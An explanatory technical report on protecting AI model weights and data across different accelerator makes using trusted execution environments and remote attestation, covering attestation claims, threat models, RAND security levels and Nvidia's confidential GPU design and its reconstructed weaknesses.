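# Running AI workloads on different accelerators with trusted execution and attestation

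## What portable AI runtimes and trusted execution are

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplication of large matrices. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators developed from graphics processors (GPUs), Google makes the TPU, and Amazon makes Trainium. Each family has its own instructions and software, so code compiled for one will not run on another. A portable runtime is software that takes one description of a model and runs the model on accelerators from different makers.

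Anyone who runs a model on a rented machine ordinarily has to trust the company that operates it, because that company's administrators can read the machine's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the operator from reading or altering the code and data inside. In attestation, a device signs a record of what it loaded and a remote party checks that record, normally before sending the device anything secret. A developer who wants to keep a model secret on several kinds of chip needs both portability and attestation, which are hard to combine.

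Supply and price are much of the reason AI companies use several kinds of chip. Anthropic's 2026 stock market filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, describes running on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs at a time when customers want more computing than the company has. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* reports that Anthropic manages this capacity as one interchangeable pool, with software that sends each job to the chips where it is most productive. Analysts in the same article point to stronger bargaining power with Nvidia and less exposure to its supply problems. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic's Claude model was running on a million Trainium 2 chips, most of them for inference, which means running a trained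 model for its users. OpenAI is also diversifying, and in June 2026 it announced Jalapeño, an inference accelerator developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* noted that engineering samples had already run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a model that OpenAI was then serving from Cerebras chips. Anthropic says its flexibility took years to build, and Mint's analysts doubt that smaller firms would find the effort worthwhile.

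### One multiplication, from model file to chip

OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* traces a small program through XLA, an open-source compiler that several hardware and software companies develop together. The program multiplies two matrices, scales the result by 0.125 and flips its sign. The first matrix is 1,024 by 512 and holds 8-bit integers, and the second is 512 by 2,048 and holds 16-bit floating-point numbers. Their product takes about a billion multiplications, which is a routine step in a large model.

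In a real model, the second matrix would be part of the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A model file typically holds the weights and a description of the operations to perform on them. Developers write the operations in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX. The description does not depend on the hardware unless they have added custom code for one chip.

The framework translates the description into an intermediate representation, a hardware-neutral form of a program from which a compiler generates code for each chip. XLA accepts StableHLO, a versioned set of about 100 operations, and converts it into a similar internal form, HLO. In HLO the example takes eight lines of text: two inputs, a conversion from integers to floating point, the matrix product, the constant 0.125, a line that spreads the constant over a full matrix, the scaling and the sign change. The text fixes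 the shape of every matrix, and the compiler later chooses how to arrange the numbers in memory to suit the chip.

The next stage is the kernel, a function that runs on the accelerator itself. According to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*, XLA first makes improvements that apply to any hardware, then passes the program to a backend, the part of the compiler that handles one kind of chip. On an Nvidia GPU, the backend merges the conversion, the product, the scaling and the sign change into a single kernel, so the GPU doesn't have to write intermediate results to its main memory and read them back. Triton, a code generator, divides the work into tiles. The tiles in OpenXLA's printout are 64 by 64 numbers, so the full result would take 512 of them. Triton emits PTX, a low-level Nvidia language that Nvidia's own software turns into machine code for a particular generation of GPU. For many common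 operations, the backend can skip code generation and call a finished routine from one of Nvidia's libraries. Optimisation also changes the arithmetic slightly, because the original text scales the product in 16-bit numbers, while the optimised version scales it in 32-bit numbers and then rounds back to 16-bit.

The remaining layers get the kernel running. OpenXLA's runtime interface, PJRT, gives frameworks one set of calls for every device. Google's *PJRT Simplifying ML Hardware and Framework Integration* (2023) describes how the framework finds a plugin for the chip and loads it as a dynamic library. The plugin packages a compiler and a runtime for that hardware. Below the plugin, the vendor's driver reserves memory on the device, loads the machine code and queues it, and the device's firmware then takes over.

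If the developer now moves the program to a TPU, the eight lines can stay the same. The memory layout, the kernel, any library routines, the plugin, the driver and the firmware all change, but the runtime hides these changes. StableHLO hides the layout and tiling, the backend hides whether the code came from a generator or a vendor's library, and PJRT hides the driver. This is deliberate. OpenXLA's *PJRT C++ Device API Overview* states a long-term aim of making device-specific implementations opaque to frameworks.

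Vendors' stacks still differ beneath a portable runtime. Leppänen, Lotvonen and Jääskeläinen (2022), in *Cross-vendor programming abstraction for diverse heterogeneous platforms*, found no widely adopted layer that spanned the makers' own stacks (CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD, Level Zero for Intel), so each stack needed its own backend. PJRT has since become more widely used, and Google's *PJRT Plugin to Accelerate Machine Learning* (2024) lists Apple, Google, Nvidia and Intel chips among those that use it. But a common interface only gives frameworks one way to reach the separate backends. Someone still has to write each backend, and anyone making a security claim about the whole system has to account for all of them.

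### What a trusted execution environment protects

Encryption protects data on a disk or network, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute on it. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed to protect data during that computation. Under the definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, a TEE gives some assurance that unauthorised parties can neither read nor change the data inside it, and cannot change the code. Confidential computing is the use of hardware-based, attested TEEs to protect data in use.

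The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how the processor keeps a workload's memory encrypted under a key that no software on the host can read. The processor decrypts data as it arrives from memory, computes on it in isolation from other programs, and encrypts the result before writing it back. Intel's SGX, the best known of the older designs, applies this to part of a single program. Developers had to restructure their applications to use SGX, and it did not support GPUs. Those drawbacks helped lead to confidential virtual machines, which run entirely inside a CPU's TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both work this way, and they run existing applications without source code changes.

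By design, a TEE does not prevent the operator from switching the machine off or keep the workload's starting image secret. The processor must start from unencrypted code, so developers cannot put secrets in the image and have to deliver them afterwards. Overall, ANSSI considers the technology a useful extra layer of defence, but not enough to stop a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks.

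The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on a component, so a flaw in any trusted component can break the claim. On an ordinary cloud server, the base includes the operator's firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines). A TEE is supposed to remove those, leaving two parts that ANSSI calls the manufacturer's part (the processor and its firmware) and the user-provided part (everything inside the confidential virtual machine). Despite the name, cloud companies often supply some of the user-provided part, namely the firmware that boots the virtual machine. For an AI workload, the user-provided part also includes the framework, the PJRT plugin with its compiler, the vendor's libraries and the part of the driver that runs in the virtual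 machine. Changing the accelerator therefore changes the trusted computing base, even if the developer has not changed the model.

The root of trust is the component that has to come first, with nothing beneath it to check it. It is usually a key and some boot code fixed in the chip. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, says these components must be secure by design because everything else builds on them. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives a more precise test. It says roots of trust are mostly the components about which the device produces no evidence, so someone else has to vouch for them. In practice, the chip's maker does this.

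A TEE on the CPU does not by itself protect a model on an accelerator. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that the CPU organises the work, but the weights sit in the accelerator's memory, and an attacker who can read that memory can copy them. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with its own TEE, and the feature shipped in July 2023. Other makers have taken different approaches or have not added a TEE.

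### One attestation, step by step

In the simplest case, which involves a single device with a TEE, a model developer stores encrypted weights on a rented machine and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The server should release the key only to the developer's inference program, running unmodified inside a genuine TEE. RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lists protecting a machine learning model among its use cases.

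1. The checking side sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted. An operator who recorded a good report last month cannot replay it, because the old report has the wrong number in it.

2. The device looks up its measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware, software or configuration, which the device records before using the thing it has hashed. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. The TEE hashes the starting image as the host loads it. After that, each stage of a well-designed boot process hashes the next stage before starting it: the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, for example, and the kernel can measure the application.

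3. The device signs. Write *m* for the measurements, *v* for the processor model, firmware version and security settings, *n* for the nonce, and *p* for a public key that the program has just generated inside the TEE. The device signs the bundle (*m*, *v*, *n*, *p*) with a private key that its hardware protects. The signed bundle is the evidence.

4. The checking side verifies the signature and follows the certificate chain. The chip's maker has signed a certificate for the device's key, perhaps through intermediate certificates, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the maker publishes. A valid chain shows that a genuine chip produced the evidence. It does not show whose building the chip is in, which matters because someone with physical possession has more ways to attack it.

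5. The checking side compares *m* and *v* with reference values, the known-good measurements. The test may be strict equality, membership in a list or a range, such as any firmware from a given version upwards.

6. The checking side issues a verdict, which RFC 9334 calls an attestation result, and signs it. The verdict can be a bare yes or no, or a fuller description of the device.

7. The key server applies its own rules to the verdict and, if satisfied, encrypts the decryption key under *p*. Only the program that generated *p* holds the matching private key. Without *p* in the evidence, an operator could show a report from a healthy machine and collect the secret on a compromised one.

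Even a correct attestation exchange has limits. The nonce shows that the device signed recently, but the measurement may date from a startup weeks earlier. ANSSI warns that, after startup, a host can add memory pages whose contents never enter the report, so the measured code must not run anything it has not checked. Attestation also covers only what the device loaded. A user may also want assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) calls "computational integrity". For a signed report to support that assurance, the TEE has to remain secure for the whole run, and something has to connect the output to the attested session.

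RFC 9334 names the parties to such an exchange, and most later work on attestation uses its vocabulary.

| Role | What it does | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence | The device with the TEE |
| Verifier | Checks evidence and issues the attestation result | The checking service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The developer's key server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign | The chip's maker |
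| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good measurements | The maker for firmware, the developer for its program |
| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for checking evidence | Whoever runs the checking service |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for acting on results | The developer's administrators |

One company can hold several of these roles, and who holds which can determine whether trusted execution is of any use. ANSSI notes that cloud companies often run the service that hands out the keys. The customer then still has to trust the operator, however good the hardware is.

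RFC 9334 describes two routes for the messages. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the device first obtains a signed result from the verifier, which it can then show to any number of relying parties. The choice matters more when there are several makes of chip, because the relying party never handles a vendor's evidence under the passport model.

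An AI server usually contains several devices, such as a CPU and eight GPUs, each with its own keys and measurements. Composite attestation is a single appraisal of evidence from several devices that work together. It depends on binding, which is proof that the separate pieces of evidence come from the same machine and the same session.

### Exact identity against portability

Any change to a piece of software changes its hash. Two kernels that compute the same product with different tile sizes have unrelated hashes, as do a driver and its next security update. A signed measurement is useful because it detects such changes, but a portable runtime exists to let the software vary underneath a fixed model. A developer who serves one model on four chip families, with two hardware generations of each and three compiler releases in use, has up to 24 compiled forms of the model, not counting differences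 in drivers and firmware.

RFC 9334 allows a verifier to accept any measurement on a list, so in principle it can handle 24 reference values. But the hashes don't show that all 24 entries compute the same model or that none contains a back door, so the relying party has to trust whoever made the list. The developer could instead measure the StableHLO text, which is the same on every chip. That measurement identifies the compiler's input but not its output, so the compiler, plugin and driver must also be measured.

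Hardware has a similar problem, since each maker has its own root of trust and certificate chain, and often its own evidence format. RFC 9334 offers a partial remedy. A verifier can translate vendor-specific evidence into vendor-neutral results, so that a key server needs only one set of rules and one verifier's signature to check. This is probably the most useful idea in the document for anyone with a mixed fleet. However, RFC 9334 also says that results for different devices differ in strength. If the verifier reduces these results to a yes or a no, a chip that isolates and attests its own memory can look the same as one that relies on the CPU beside it.

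That difference matters for the interchangeable pools of chips that AI companies now want. elsiejang1 argues that if a scheduler can send a model to any chip in the pool, the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip. A developer can restrict its most sensitive weights to chips with strong attestation, but it then loses some of the flexibility that it bought the other chips for.

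## Deciding what must be proved, and against whom

A key server that may release a model's weights to any chip in a mixed pool needs a rule that states which facts the chip must prove. The word "attested" is too vague for this rule because people use it for claims of very different strength. It helps to distinguish seven such claims.

1. The device is genuine. A signature supports this if its certificate chain ends at the maker's root certificate.
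2. Its firmware and settings are acceptable. The device signs its version numbers and security settings, and the verifier compares them with reference values.
3. It loaded a given program. The evidence is a signed measurement that matches a reference value, together with a fresh nonce.
4. The program ran unaltered. This takes hardware isolation for the whole run and a program without exploitable flaws.
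5. This output came from that run. The signed evidence has to include a hash of the input and the output.
6. The output is numerically right. Someone has to recompute some or all of it, or check a mathematical proof of the computation.
7. Nothing relevant ran elsewhere. This takes an account of every machine that could have done the work, which no single device can sign.

Standard attestation covers claims only up to claim 3, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes as evidence that a genuine TEE launched the approved software. The relying party must therefore infer claim 4, trusting the hardware to have kept everyone else out and the program not to have let anyone in. A bug in the code that reads incoming requests could let an attacker take over the program without changing the startup measurement. Researchers have worked on this gap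 for years, and *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites an early argument by Kil and colleagues that attestation must cover a program's behaviour while it runs.

Accelerators make claim 4 harder to prove, because the host feeds them a stream of separate kernels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* of composition attacks, in which a compromised host arranges individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. Signing every kernel doesn't prevent this. They suggest that firmware could check the order of operations, or that organisations could run only fused kernels they have verified not to leak. Each compiler backend fuses operations differently, so organisations would have to repeat that verification for each make of chip.

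To prove claim 5, the program can hash its input and output and have the TEE sign the hash. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the signed document contains the program's measurement and Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the input and *r* is the response. Anyone who has *x* and *r* can recompute the hash. But the TEE signs whatever hash the program supplies, so claim 5 depends on claims 3 and 4.

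*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds the identity of the model. The TEE first signs a commitment to the model, *a*, and a commitment to the inputs, *b*. It then signs a hash of (*s*, *b*, *a*, *y*), where *s* is the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and *y* is the output. Tampering with the model or any input invalidates the final signature. Customers of the large AI services could not get such evidence in September 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer attested inference through their APIs, although Google and Amazon rent out machines with TEEs.

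A genuine chip running the right program can still return a wrong arithmetic result, a problem that the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes as silent data corruption. Many defective chips pass their factory tests, and such a chip can still sign valid evidence, so claim 6 needs a different kind of check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes proofs that would stop someone who holds the real model from passing off a different output as the model's. These proofs don't need a TEE, so a system could establish claim 6 without establishing the first five. Recomputing on a second make of chip is simpler, but different chips round differently, so the comparison needs a tolerance.

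### The adversaries

The least powerful adversary is another tenant, meaning another customer of the same data centre. Cloud companies may divide one accelerator among several customers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears the accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. A tenant might also break out of its virtual machine or infer secrets through a side channel such as timing. Claim 2 matters most here because firmware and settings control the isolation between customers.

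A privileged operator can do much more. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from an AI security company and an AI developer, assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machines, network and storage. The attacker could be an employee or an outsider who has broken in, so even a customer who trusts the cloud company faces this threat. Claims 1 to 4 are mainly a defence against this attacker.

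Someone with physical access can probe the memory, the wiring or the chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models, even though researchers have shown such attacks working against TEEs.

The chip vendor is the hardest adversary to guard against. It holds the root key and signs the firmware, so it could certify a fake device or sign firmware that contains a back door, and the evidence would pass every check. An intruder inside the vendor could do the same. Claims 1 to 5 depend on the vendor's honesty and security.

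Using several vendors can make this better or worse. Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors from different suppliers in series, so an attacker has to defeat both. Accelerators in a pool work in parallel, so an attacker who wants the weights needs to defeat only the weakest. A second vendor can help with claim 6, though, because two unrelated chips are unlikely to produce the same error.

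### Three parties with different needs

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and data centre operators. Each party could be an adversary of the other two, and each needs different claims proved.

The model owner needs proof of claims 1 to 4 before it releases the decryption key, because it cannot take the weights back. Claims 5 and 6 matter less to it, since a wrong answer doesn't expose the weights. The data owner also needs proof of claims 1 to 4 before sending anything private. It then needs proof of claim 5 for each answer, and of claim 6 if a serious decision depends on the number.

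The operator, by contrast, needs protection from the workload inside the TEE but cannot look inside. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that a tenant's workload may contain malicious code or try to break out into the host. Most of the seven claims reassure the operator's customers but do little for the operator. Claim 3 helps somewhat if the operator can match the measurement to source code it has read.

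All three parties have this problem, because a measurement identifies a program without showing that it is well behaved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to audit the source code. They also want the build to be reproducible, so that each party can compile the source itself and check that it gets the same binary. If one party builds the program alone, the others have to trust that it added nothing to the source.

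### RAND's three requirements

RAND (2024) published an influential set of requirements in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based on interviews with more than 30 experts. The report defines five security levels. Security Level 4 (SL4) is for threats such as leading state-sponsored hacking groups, and SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From SL4 upwards, RAND called for confidential computing where available, with three conditions:

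- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- A key that the TEE generates, and that exists only inside it, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code, which outputs nothing except the model's response.

The first condition widens the set of adversaries, and the last two depend on claims 1 to 4. None of them requires claim 5 or 6, because RAND focused on weight theft and set model integrity aside. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged the technology not ready for production in mid-2024 and noted that the GPU versions had no protection against physical attacks. It considered SL5 impossible at the time.

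Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, dated March 2026, aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. They want the accelerator to have its own identity key and to control access to its own memory, so that the host cannot override it. They also ask for encrypted links between chips and tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted. They judged that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs fell short because memory isolation and code verification still depended on a TEE in the CPU. Commercial threat models also still excluded physical attacks, so RAND's first condition remained unmet almost two years later.

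Other bodies have since published broader requirements. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) reports that the European standards body ETSI released a security baseline, TS 104 033, in June. The baseline covers confidential computing and, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, isolation between users who share accelerators. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 framework to research know-how. Some of that know-how could leak in a brief conversation, and a TEE cannot prevent that.

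### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design for inference. The weights are kept encrypted in ordinary storage, and a loader program inside a TEE obtains the key through attestation and runs the model. Because one loader can serve many models, its measurement does not identify the model. A user who wants to verify which model answered also needs a hash of the weights in the evidence.

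Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The cloud company's own service is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account could change the access policy and decrypt the weights. The owner can run the service on its own machine, but must then build it securely and check the attestation correctly. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. RAND's second condition effectively requires this last option, which is difficult on TEEs without persistent storage.

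When a loader is found to have a flaw, the owner also has to remove its measurement from the access policy's accepted list. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old loader, and the policy would accept its evidence because that evidence is still genuine. In a mixed pool, the owner has to update a separate list for each make of chip.

In the first of two approaches the paper describes for the accelerator, the accelerator has its own TEE, decrypts the data internally and disables its debugging features. If only the accelerator can obtain the key, the host passes along encrypted data and doesn't need a TEE. Otherwise the host's CPU also needs a TEE, because it has to decrypt the data and encrypt it again for the accelerator.

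The second approach, a fallback for accelerators with no TEE of their own, attaches the accelerator to the CPU's TEE. Hardware can ensure that only the TEE reaches the accelerator, or the designer can treat the whole virtual machine, accelerator included, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the fallback is "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator and some side-channel attacks may work. They add that a secure version also needs memory encryption, isolation inside the accelerator and a way to switch off debugging. Accelerators without a TEE may well lack these features, so the fallback is likely to be weakest on the chips that most need it. elsiejang1 describes a newer AMD scheme that encrypts the link, although the GPU still has no TEE.

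The design covers inference on a single accelerator. It does not cover connections between accelerators, or the rest of the model's lifecycle. An insecure backup of the weights would defeat the design, no matter how strong the server's evidence is.

### A hospital and two makes of chip

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a diagnostic model. A software company owns the weights, and a cloud company rents out the machines. Some machines have make A accelerators, which have their own TEE, and the rest have make B accelerators, which use the fallback. A short specification might read as follows.

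- Assets: the hospital's records and the answers about them, and the software company's weights.
- Adversaries in scope: other tenants; the cloud company's administrators and anyone who has taken over their accounts; the software company, where the records are concerned; the hospital, where the weights are concerned.
- Adversaries out of scope: people with physical access, whom the cloud company must keep out by guarding its buildings; the makers of the CPU and of both accelerators, whom everyone has to trust.
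- Not promised: that the service stays available.

| Claim | Who needs it | Evidence required | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Genuine device | Both companies' customers: hospital and software company | Certificate chain for each device | B may be unable to sign for itself |
| 2. Accepted firmware and settings | Hospital and software company | Versions on the current list, debugging off | For B, the CPU's software may have to report them |
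| 3. Given program loaded | Hospital and software company | Measurements of the loader and compiled model, hash of the weights | Separate reference values for each make |
| 4. Ran unaltered | Hospital and software company | Isolation throughout the run, audited source code | B's link and memory may be exposed |
| 5. Output from that run | Hospital | Signed hash of record, answer and model | On B, the CPU's TEE signs |
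| 6. Numerically right | Hospital | Sample recomputed on the other make | Needs an agreed tolerance |
| 7. Nothing ran elsewhere | Hospital, to rule out other uses of its records | Contract and audit, since attestation of one server cannot show it | None |

The hospital might reasonably decide that make B is not good enough for records that identify patients. It shouldn't leave that decision to the scheduler, which belongs to the cloud company and is therefore under an adversary's control. The hospital can check the evidence itself and encrypt each record with a public key whose matching private key is held only by an attested machine of make A. If the scheduler sends the record to a machine of make B, that machine cannot read it. The software company can apply its own rule in the same way when it releases the key to the weights, so a request will run only on machines that both accept.

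To apply such rules, the hospital and the software company need more than a yes or no from a verifier. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format that lets a relying party judge different aspects of a device's trustworthiness separately and apply one policy to different kinds of device. The hospital could then require memory isolation in the accelerator itself for identifiable records and accept less for anonymised ones. Make B could still recompute a sample of anonymised cases to check make A's answers, if the software company is willing to put its weights on make B.

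## How a confidential GPU works and what it costs

Nvidia's data centre GPUs are a real example of make A in the hospital example, the accelerator with its own TEE. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and has kept it in the two generations since, Blackwell and Rubin. The company publishes overviews of the design but few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study for the MLSys 2026 conference. They altered Nvidia's open-source drivers to log the drivers' exchanges with an H100, intercepted calls to the encryption library and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

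The H100 has its own TEE but still depends on the CPU's. In confidential mode, the operator assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and Nvidia's driver runs inside that virtual machine. The driver configures the GPU and shares session keys with it, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allowed for an accelerator that works without a TEE in the host, but Nvidia's design requires one.

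### From the fused key to a running program

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on each chip. According to Nvidia, software, firmware and the host system never have access to the key. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key, and two intermediate certificates link it to Nvidia's root certificate.

An administrator turns on confidential mode by setting a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next reset. Since the administrator is the adversary in most of the threat models above, the customer has to check the attestation evidence to confirm that the bit is set. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. Those counters could reveal what a workload is doing, so a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

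The reset starts a secure boot, in which each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next before running it. The GPU's Foundation Security Processor starts first, from code that nobody can change, and some servers add a separate controller that also checks its firmware. The GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver, starts next. Its firmware ships with the driver, so the driver must put a copy in unprotected memory for the GPU to fetch. This is safe as long as the GPU checks the signature on its own copy. A security processor called SEC2 starts last, and it verifies and decrypts incoming data. A valid signature shows that Nvidia issued the firmware, but the customer still needs the measurements to learn which release is running.

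In confidential mode the GPU also puts up a firewall against the host. Normally an administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window. Gu and colleagues read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. Roughly 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a nonzero value with it off, compared with 1,042 with it on. Nvidia does not document most of its registers, so the researchers could not tell whether those 1,042 values leak information. They asked Nvidia to explain them.

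The driver and the GPU then set up an authenticated session using the industry protocol SPDM. They perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets them agree on a master secret over a line that others can read. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret. The GPU System Processor and SEC2 use six each, and the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory, use 32. Each copy engine has separate keys for each direction of transfer, and separate keys for ordinary programs and the operating system's drivers.

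Before any program runs, the virtual machine should check the GPU's evidence. The GPU derives its signing key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then certifies that key with the fused key. The signed report holds 64 measurement records. A verifier checks the certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the records with reference values downloaded from Nvidia for the driver and the GPU's firmware. If everything matches, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready, and the driver starts to accept work. However, users can also set the ready flag by hand (NVIDIA, 2025, release notes for driver 580), so a running workload does not prove that anyone checked the report. A key server outside the virtual machine therefore has to request the evidence itself.

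The virtual machine can now send the weights. By default the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through what Nvidia calls a bounce buffer, a region of memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. The driver encrypts a block of weights with a session key and places it there. A copy engine fetches the block over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its devices, checks that it has not been altered, and decrypts it inside the GPU. Results return through the same steps in reverse. Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If the host captures a block and sends it again, the counts no longer match and the check fails.

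The GPU's hardware divides its memory into a large protected region, which the host cannot read, and a small open one. Once the compute units have accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks them from reaching anything outside it, so a kernel cannot copy the weights to where the host could read them. Only engines that encrypt what they write can move data out. When a program frees memory, the driver sends signed commands to wipe it, and a reset deletes the keys and clears the memory before the next customer uses the GPU.

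### Encrypted memory and guarded memory

None of these steps encrypts the GPU's main memory. An H100 or B200 keeps the weights unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. This lets the GPU compute at full speed, but protection then depends on the firewall's access control and on the difficulty of getting a probe inside the package. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, include basic physical attacks, such as tapping the PCIe link, among the threats the design addresses, but exclude sophisticated ones.

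Writers are often imprecise about whether a confidential GPU encrypts its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes weights as encrypted the whole time, including in GPU memory. NVIDIA is more careful in its release notes. It states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips, encrypts traffic between the GPU and those chips, but it makes no such statement about the B200.

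| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's private memory | The CPU encrypts it | The CPU encrypts it |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | The driver and GPU encrypt the contents | The driver and GPU encrypt the contents |
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | Access control only | Access control only |
| NVLink, the link between GPUs | Plain, where one virtual machine has several GPUs | The GPUs encrypt it |

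Against a cloud administrator who attacks only through software, a working firewall protects as well as encryption. The distinction matters to a model owner who follows RAND's advice to plan for attackers with physical access. It also matters when comparing chips, since "encrypted memory" on a data sheet may refer to the CPU's memory, the GPU's or only the link between them.

### What Blackwell changed, and what Rubin promises

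Large models need several GPUs, but Hopper's first confidential mode gave each virtual machine only one. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs, which includes the model's intermediate results.

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware on the NVLink connection, and up to eight can serve one virtual machine. Software support came later than the chips, and Nvidia's August 2025 release notes still limited each virtual machine to one B200. A user later confirmed in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink under driver 590.

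Direct device access is less mature. It is meant to let the GPU, once the CPU has checked it, read the virtual machine's private memory without a staging buffer, over a hardware-encrypted link that follows new PCIe security standards. Nertney and Mandakolathur list this among Blackwell's features, provided the CPU, firmware and driver all support it. Gu and colleagues found from the notes for driver 590 that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers. Linux first supported the new link encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid, in a paper dated June 2026, used the newer driver 595 and reported that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their machine. Anyone buying a B200 for this feature should check the release notes as well as the white paper.

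Rubin, the next generation, extends the TEE from a server to a whole rack. NVIDIA calls the Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 Rubin GPUs to 36 Vera CPUs, the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. A confidential GPU needs a CPU with a TEE, which Vera provides. Racks that paired Blackwell GPUs with Vera's predecessor, Grace, lacked one. NVIDIA's product page describes the system as in full production, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among the first adopters. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same performance across the rack as without encryption. The detailed measurements below are from Blackwell, where NVLink encryption spans at most eight GPUs, so they don't show how much encryption slows a rack of 72.

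### What the reconstruction found exposed

Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and examined whether a hostile host could read or alter each one. Nvidia had added its protections to existing software one path at a time, so how well they work varies from path to path.

The largest leak was in the commands that the driver sends to the GPU System Processor. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but not the surrounding metadata, which includes a table of 129 memory addresses showing where all the commands are. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find the table by scanning memory for a page that starts with its own address. The attacker can then watch the traffic in real time and, for longer commands, identify the command type with high accuracy. The attacker can also change the pointers that mark the next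 command to read, and so might reorder, repeat or drop commands without breaking any encryption.

Transfer times also leaked a little information. The researchers recorded all 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that measures transfer times can tell large transfers from small ones.

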